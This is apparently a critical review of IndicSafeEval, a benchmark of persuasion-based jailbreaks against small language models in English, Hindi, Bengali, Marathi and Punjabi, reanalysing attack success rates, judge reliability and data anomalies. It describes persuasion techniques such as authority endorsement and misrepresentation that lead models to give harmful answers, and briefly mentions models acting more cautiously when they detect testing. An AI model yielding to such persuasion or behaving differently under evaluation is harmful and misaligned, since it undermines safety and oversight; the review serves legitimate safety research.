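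Most of that 9-point difference comes from Sarvam-M, whose English rate was 77.5% for misrepresentation and 33.3% for authority endorsement. Among Gemma, Qwen and Llama alone, misrepresentation leads by about 2 points in English and trails by about 1 in the Indian languages. Confirmation bias is more consistent, with the lowest average rate in all five languages.

### What persuasion adds in each language

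The team also sent the plain seed requests to Gemma, Qwen and Llama. In the Indian languages, persuasion raised ASR by an average of 31.6 percentage points for Gemma, 39.1 for Qwen and 11.0 for Llama. The published comparison leaves out English, but an appendix gives the ASR for plain English requests. The interaction, which is the effect of persuasion in the Indian languages minus its effect in English, can therefore be calculated from the published figures. Rounding causes a difference of a tenth of a point for Llama.

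| Model | English, plain | English, persuasive | Indian, plain | Indian, persuasive | Interaction |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma3-4B | 39.0 | 85.4 | 42.3 | 73.9 | −14.8 |
| Qwen3-8B | 37.7 | 77.9 | 38.4 | 77.5 | −1.1 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 27.0 | 67.3 | 58.3 | 69.2 | −29.4 |

Persuasion did not raise the attack success rate (ASR) more in the Indian languages than in English for any of the three models. Without persuasion, Llama's ASR was more than twice as high in the Indian languages as in English. Persuasion raised the English rate by 40 percentage points, which almost closed the gap. In the MultiJail tests, a jailbreak text similarly narrowed the gap between languages.

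Gemma's negative interaction comes mainly from Punjabi, where its ASR was already 61.0% on plain requests and persuasion raised it only to 64.0%. In the other three Indian languages, persuasion added about 41 points, compared with 46 in English. Qwen's interaction of about 1 point is too small to distinguish from chance with 300 seeds. The published tables don't link answers to individual seeds, so nobody can calculate a proper margin of error from them. Still, chance is very unlikely to explain Llama's 29-point interaction.

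These results still support testing language and persuasion together. A benchmark of only persuasive requests would have missed Llama's language gap, and one of only plain English requests would have missed both that gap and the effect of persuasion. The results don't show that persuasion is especially dangerous in Indian languages.

A negative interaction may arise partly because the rate of harmful answers was already at or near its maximum. Llama gave answers scored as harmful to every plain request about political lobbying in Hindi, Bengali and Marathi, so persuasion could not raise those rates. The arguments may also have become less persuasive in translation.

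The team also states that plain requests succeed much more often in the Indian languages than in English, with similar trends for all three models. This is true of Llama, but Qwen's rates differed by less than a point on average, and Gemma's plain ASR was lower in Hindi and Marathi than in English.

Another appendix gives results for two more techniques, evidence-based persuasion and expert endorsement, which the headline averages leave out. In the Indian languages, Gemma's ASR was 41.6% with evidence-based persuasion and 31.0% with expert endorsement, compared with 42.3% on plain requests. Qwen's was 39.8% and 44.0%, compared with 38.4%. If the averages included all eight techniques, persuasion would raise ASR by about 22 points for Gemma instead of 31.6, and by about 30 for Qwen instead of 39.1.

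The team may have written or scored those extra prompts differently. Gemma's rate was 31% for expert endorsement and 76% for authority endorsement, although the two closely resemble each other. On political lobbying, its rate fell from 96% for plain requests to 25% for the evidence-based versions, which is strange because the model already answered nearly all the requests without the evidence. Until the team explains these differences, it is safer to say that six particular sets of rewordings raised the ASR than that persuasion in general did.

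### Categories taken from a company's policy

IndicSafeEval reports government decision-making and political lobbying as the most vulnerable categories, with average ASRs of about 74% and 72%. Hate speech had the lowest, at 46%. The team suggests that political requests are ambiguous and therefore hard to cover with fixed safety rules. The plain requests point to a simpler explanation. The table averages Gemma, Qwen and Llama over the four Indian languages, in percent:

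| Category | Plain | Persuasive | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Illegal activity | 18 | 78 | +60 |
| Physical harm | 31 | 80 | +49 |
| Malware | 32 | 76 | +44 |
| Fraud | 29 | 66 | +37 |
| Privacy violation | 40 | 70 | +30 |
| Hate speech | 27 | 56 | +29 |
| Government decision-making | 56 | 82 | +26 |
| Economic harm | 71 | 77 | +6 |
| Financial advice | 64 | 64 | 0 |
| Political lobbying | 95 | 85 | −10 |

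The models answered nearly all the lobbying requests without any persuasion, so a high ASR there is not evidence that persuasion works. Persuasion had its largest effect on requests for help with illegal activity, which the models usually refused when asked plainly.

Older models behaved similarly. Shen and colleagues found that GPT-4 answered 97.3% of plain lobbying questions and 80.0% of plain questions about financial advice in 2023. They counted an answer only if it did what the question asked. One of their lobbying questions concerns campaign emails for different demographic groups. OpenAI's policy may have forbidden such emails, but many people would consider them ordinary political work.

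Refusals in government decision-making, financial advice and political lobbying depend heavily on what a company chooses to allow. Without these three categories, the average effect of persuasion in the Indian languages is larger, at about 40 points for Gemma, 51 for Qwen and 19 for Llama. Anyone building a refusal test should therefore run the plain requests first and question any category in which almost every model complies.

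The results for financial advice may have an additional fault. Llama's ASR was zero for four of the six techniques in Bengali and three in Hindi. For the remaining techniques it ranged from 40% to 80%, and on plain requests it was 60% in Bengali and 77% in Hindi. Missing answers or a software error seem more likely to explain the zeros than perfect refusals. The team nevertheless describes financial advice as Llama's least vulnerable category. Omitting that category raises Llama's average ASR in Bengali from 68.9% to 74.4%.

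The team judged each model by its corresponding company policy, so the same answer could break the rules for one model and not for another. To test how much this affected the scores, the team rescored some answers with a combined policy. The average for each language changed by less than 3 points, although rates for individual techniques moved by as much as 15. Most of the original rates in this test match Qwen's results for illegal activity, which any policy would forbid, so the test provides little reassurance about the scores for lobbying or financial advice.

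### Rewordings, translations and real messages

The team told the language model to rewrite each seed with slightly more detail and a setting in everyday Indian life, while keeping its purpose exactly the same. These instructions can conflict, because the added detail or new setting can change the purpose.

One published example is a request for a general explanation of how cyberattacks happen, which an introductory security course would cover. Other examples are requests for operational detail, which the responses provided, so not every prompt is this general, but the overall proportion that are is unknown. The appendix describes a check of the 120 guide examples against their seeds, but no equivalent check of the 1,800 English prompts that the model then wrote.

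The judge could make this problem worse, because it appears to receive the persuasive version of the request instead of the seed, and its instructions say that the model should not comply. *How Johnny Can Persuade LLMs to Jailbreak Them* used a stricter rule, judging answers against the original plain request and counting only the top score of 5.

The translations seem good. One native speaker per language rated 50 sentences from 1 to 5, averaging 4.87 for preserving the meaning, 4.73 for preserving harmful intent and 4.62 for fluency. Hindi scored lowest for fluency, at 4.36. These ratings cover fewer than 3% of the 7,200 translations, and they compare each translation only with its English source, so a faithful translation could score perfectly even if the English prompt had drifted from its seed. The similarly named *IndicSafe* used its manual review to make corrections, replacing 28 of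 the 720 prompts its reviewers checked.

The ratings measure translation quality, so high ratings also don't show that anyone in Mumbai or Kolkata would argue this way, though the team calls the prompts realistic. A language model wrote the arguments in English, and a fluent translation keeps the model's choice of authorities and order of reasons. The published examples use each language's standard script and include none of the romanised Hindi or mixed Hindi and English that many people type.

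### Why Punjabi looks safer

Punjabi had the lowest ASR, but that does not make the models safer in Punjabi. Without Nanda, the average refusal rate was 13.3% in Punjabi, within the range of 12.0% to 14.6% for the other three Indian languages. The lower ASR comes from answers that scored 2 or 3, which were vague or only partly harmful. These made up about 19% of answers in Punjabi and 11% in Bengali.

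Llama refused only 3.4% of Punjabi requests, its lowest rate in any of the four languages, and 24.6% of its Punjabi answers were partly harmful. If the benchmark also counted scores of 3 as successful attacks, Llama's ASR would be higher in Punjabi (89.7%) than in Hindi (79.8%). Gemma, by contrast, refused about twice as often in Punjabi as in Bengali.

The team then tested whether the language of the answer matters, using Punjabi prompts about illegal activity. The ASR was 68.9% without an instruction to answer in English and 82.2% with it. The experiment seems to cover only one model, Gemma, and 180 prompts based on 30 seeds, because the rates without the instruction match Gemma's exactly. The ASR rose for all six techniques, although for two of them it rose by only one answer out of 30.

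Gemma's ASR for the same category was 88.9% when both the prompts and the answers could be in English. Changing only the language of the answer therefore closed about two-thirds of the 20-point gap between Punjabi and English. The team concludes that lower ASRs in some languages may partly reflect weaker writing ability rather than better safety training. The large number of partly harmful answers in Punjabi is consistent with this explanation.

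Two other explanations are possible. Gemini may recognise harmful content more reliably in English than in Punjabi. Translating the English answers into Punjabi and judging them again would test this. Adding any instruction about how to answer could also make the model more compliant, and replacing "English" with "Punjabi" in the instruction would test that.

The experiment also doesn't show how often the models answered in Punjabi. In one published example, a model answers a Punjabi prompt in Telugu, a southern Indian language with a different script. Such an answer may be useless to the person who asked, even if the judge scores it as fully harmful.

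Another comparison in the appendix seems to support the idea that Punjabi answers contain less harmful detail. Gemini ranked Qwen's answers to the same prompt in the four languages and rated the Punjabi answer least harmful about 95% of the time. Qwen's ASR was only 5 to 6 points lower in Punjabi than in the other languages, so the ranking may reflect differences in severity that ASR doesn't measure. However, Gemini was the judge in both tests, so a weakness in reading Punjabi would affect both.

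### What the human check supports

Native speakers scored 100 answers in each language using the same rubric as Gemini. On average, they judged 67% of these answers harmful, while Gemini judged 73% harmful. Gemini's rate was higher in every language, by 4 to 8 percentage points. An error of that size could account for some of the differences between languages but is much too small to explain rises of 30 or 40 points after persuasion, unless Gemini makes far more mistakes on answers to persuasive requests.

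The samples themselves are puzzling. The team describes them as random, but Gemini's rates on them are very different from its rates on the full set:

| Language | Gemini, full set | Gemini, sample | People, sample |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bengali | 66.4% | 88% | 80% |
| Hindi | 72.3% | 54% | 49% |
| Marathi | 66.5% | 78% | 71% |
| Punjabi | 58.6% | 72% | 68% |

The ASR of a random sample of 100 would usually be within about 10 points of the full set's, but the Bengali sample is 22 points above and the Hindi sample is 18 points below. Hindi has the highest ASR in the main results and the lowest in the human check. The check therefore can't confirm the main ranking, but it doesn't prove the ranking wrong either, since the samples may contain different mixtures of models and categories.

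The agreement check counts a score of 3 as unsafe, while the main results count only scores of 4 or above. With the lower cut-off, Cohen's kappa was between 0.81 and 0.89 for three of the languages and 1.00 for Punjabi. The judge and the human raters reported rates of 72% and 68% on the same Punjabi answers, which is compatible with perfect agreement only if the two calculations used different cut-offs. The team should repeat the check with a cut-off of 4, because the headline results depend on it.

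### Larger and newer models

The team tested Llama-3.3-70B and OpenAI's GPT-4o-mini on physical harm in the four Indian languages to see whether the results extend beyond small models. The two models' average ASRs were 46.8% and 46.1%, which the team takes as evidence that the weakness persists in larger models. Both rates are high, but much lower than the 75% to 83% that the four main models other than Nanda had in the same category. The published results for these two models don't cover plain requests, so it is unclear how much of their ASR was due to persuasion.

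Some of GPT-4o-mini's answers also appear to be missing. Its Hindi rates include 41.18%, 17.65% and 15.79%, which are possible only if the team scored 17, 17 and 19 answers for those techniques instead of 30. If OpenAI's systems blocked the rest, users would have received no harmful help from them, and counting them as safe would reduce the 41.18% rate to about 23%.

None of the models tested is among the leading systems of 2026. In the English audit by Latif and colleagues, newer models differed widely in how they responded to persuasion, so a company can't use IndicSafeEval to predict how a current commercial chatbot would respond to a persuasive request in Marathi. The results are more useful to someone deploying one of the small open models, because they show that its refusals are unreliable in all five languages.

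### What a revised version would change

The team acknowledges that four languages cannot represent the many others with less training data, and that each test is a single message. It also notes that software wrote the prompts with a fixed list of techniques, while real users may combine several. It recommends adding cultural content, more human evaluation and further safety measures.

The code is public, but the full set of prompts will be shared only with certified researchers who agree to conditions. This restriction reduces the risk of misuse and slows the spread of the prompts into training data, but it also makes it harder for outsiders to find drifted requests or explain the unusual results.

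A revised version could keep the basic design and make the following changes:

1. **Test every model with plain and persuasive requests in all five languages.** With 300 seeds and the three strongest techniques in the Indian languages (authority endorsement, logical appeal and misrepresentation), this takes 6,000 prompts per model. The present design would need 10,500 to include the plain requests.
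2. **Check the English versions before translation.** Reviewers who spend two minutes on each of the 900 persuasive versions would need 30 hours.
3. **Report the policy-based categories separately.** The 90 seeds on lobbying, financial advice and government decisions can still show whether a model follows a company's rules, but they should not affect the main ASR.
4. **Have native speakers write some of the arguments.** A second set for 100 of the seeds in each Indian language would show whether translation weakened the persuasion. Some writers should use romanised text and mixed languages if they normally do so.
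5. **Add harmless requests with the same kinds of appeal.** These would show whether Nanda resists persuasion in Bengali or simply refuses too much.
6. **Judge each answer against its seed.** Native speakers should check random samples from every model and language, including answers to plain requests, with the same cut-off as the main results.
7. **Include current commercial models and short conversations.** The team should report blocked and missing answers separately for each model.

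A model may also behave more cautiously if it detects that it is being tested. *Evaluation Awareness Beyond English* (2026) examines this in Indian languages by telling the model that it is undergoing a formal safety evaluation. Adding such a notice to a small sample of IndicSafeEval's prompts would show whether it changes the models' refusal rates.

The team could make the results easier to check without releasing any dangerous text by publishing a table of each answer's score, with a code for its seed, model, language and technique. Other researchers could then calculate the missing margins of error, investigate the zeros in Llama's results and find out which seeds the models answer without any persuasion.
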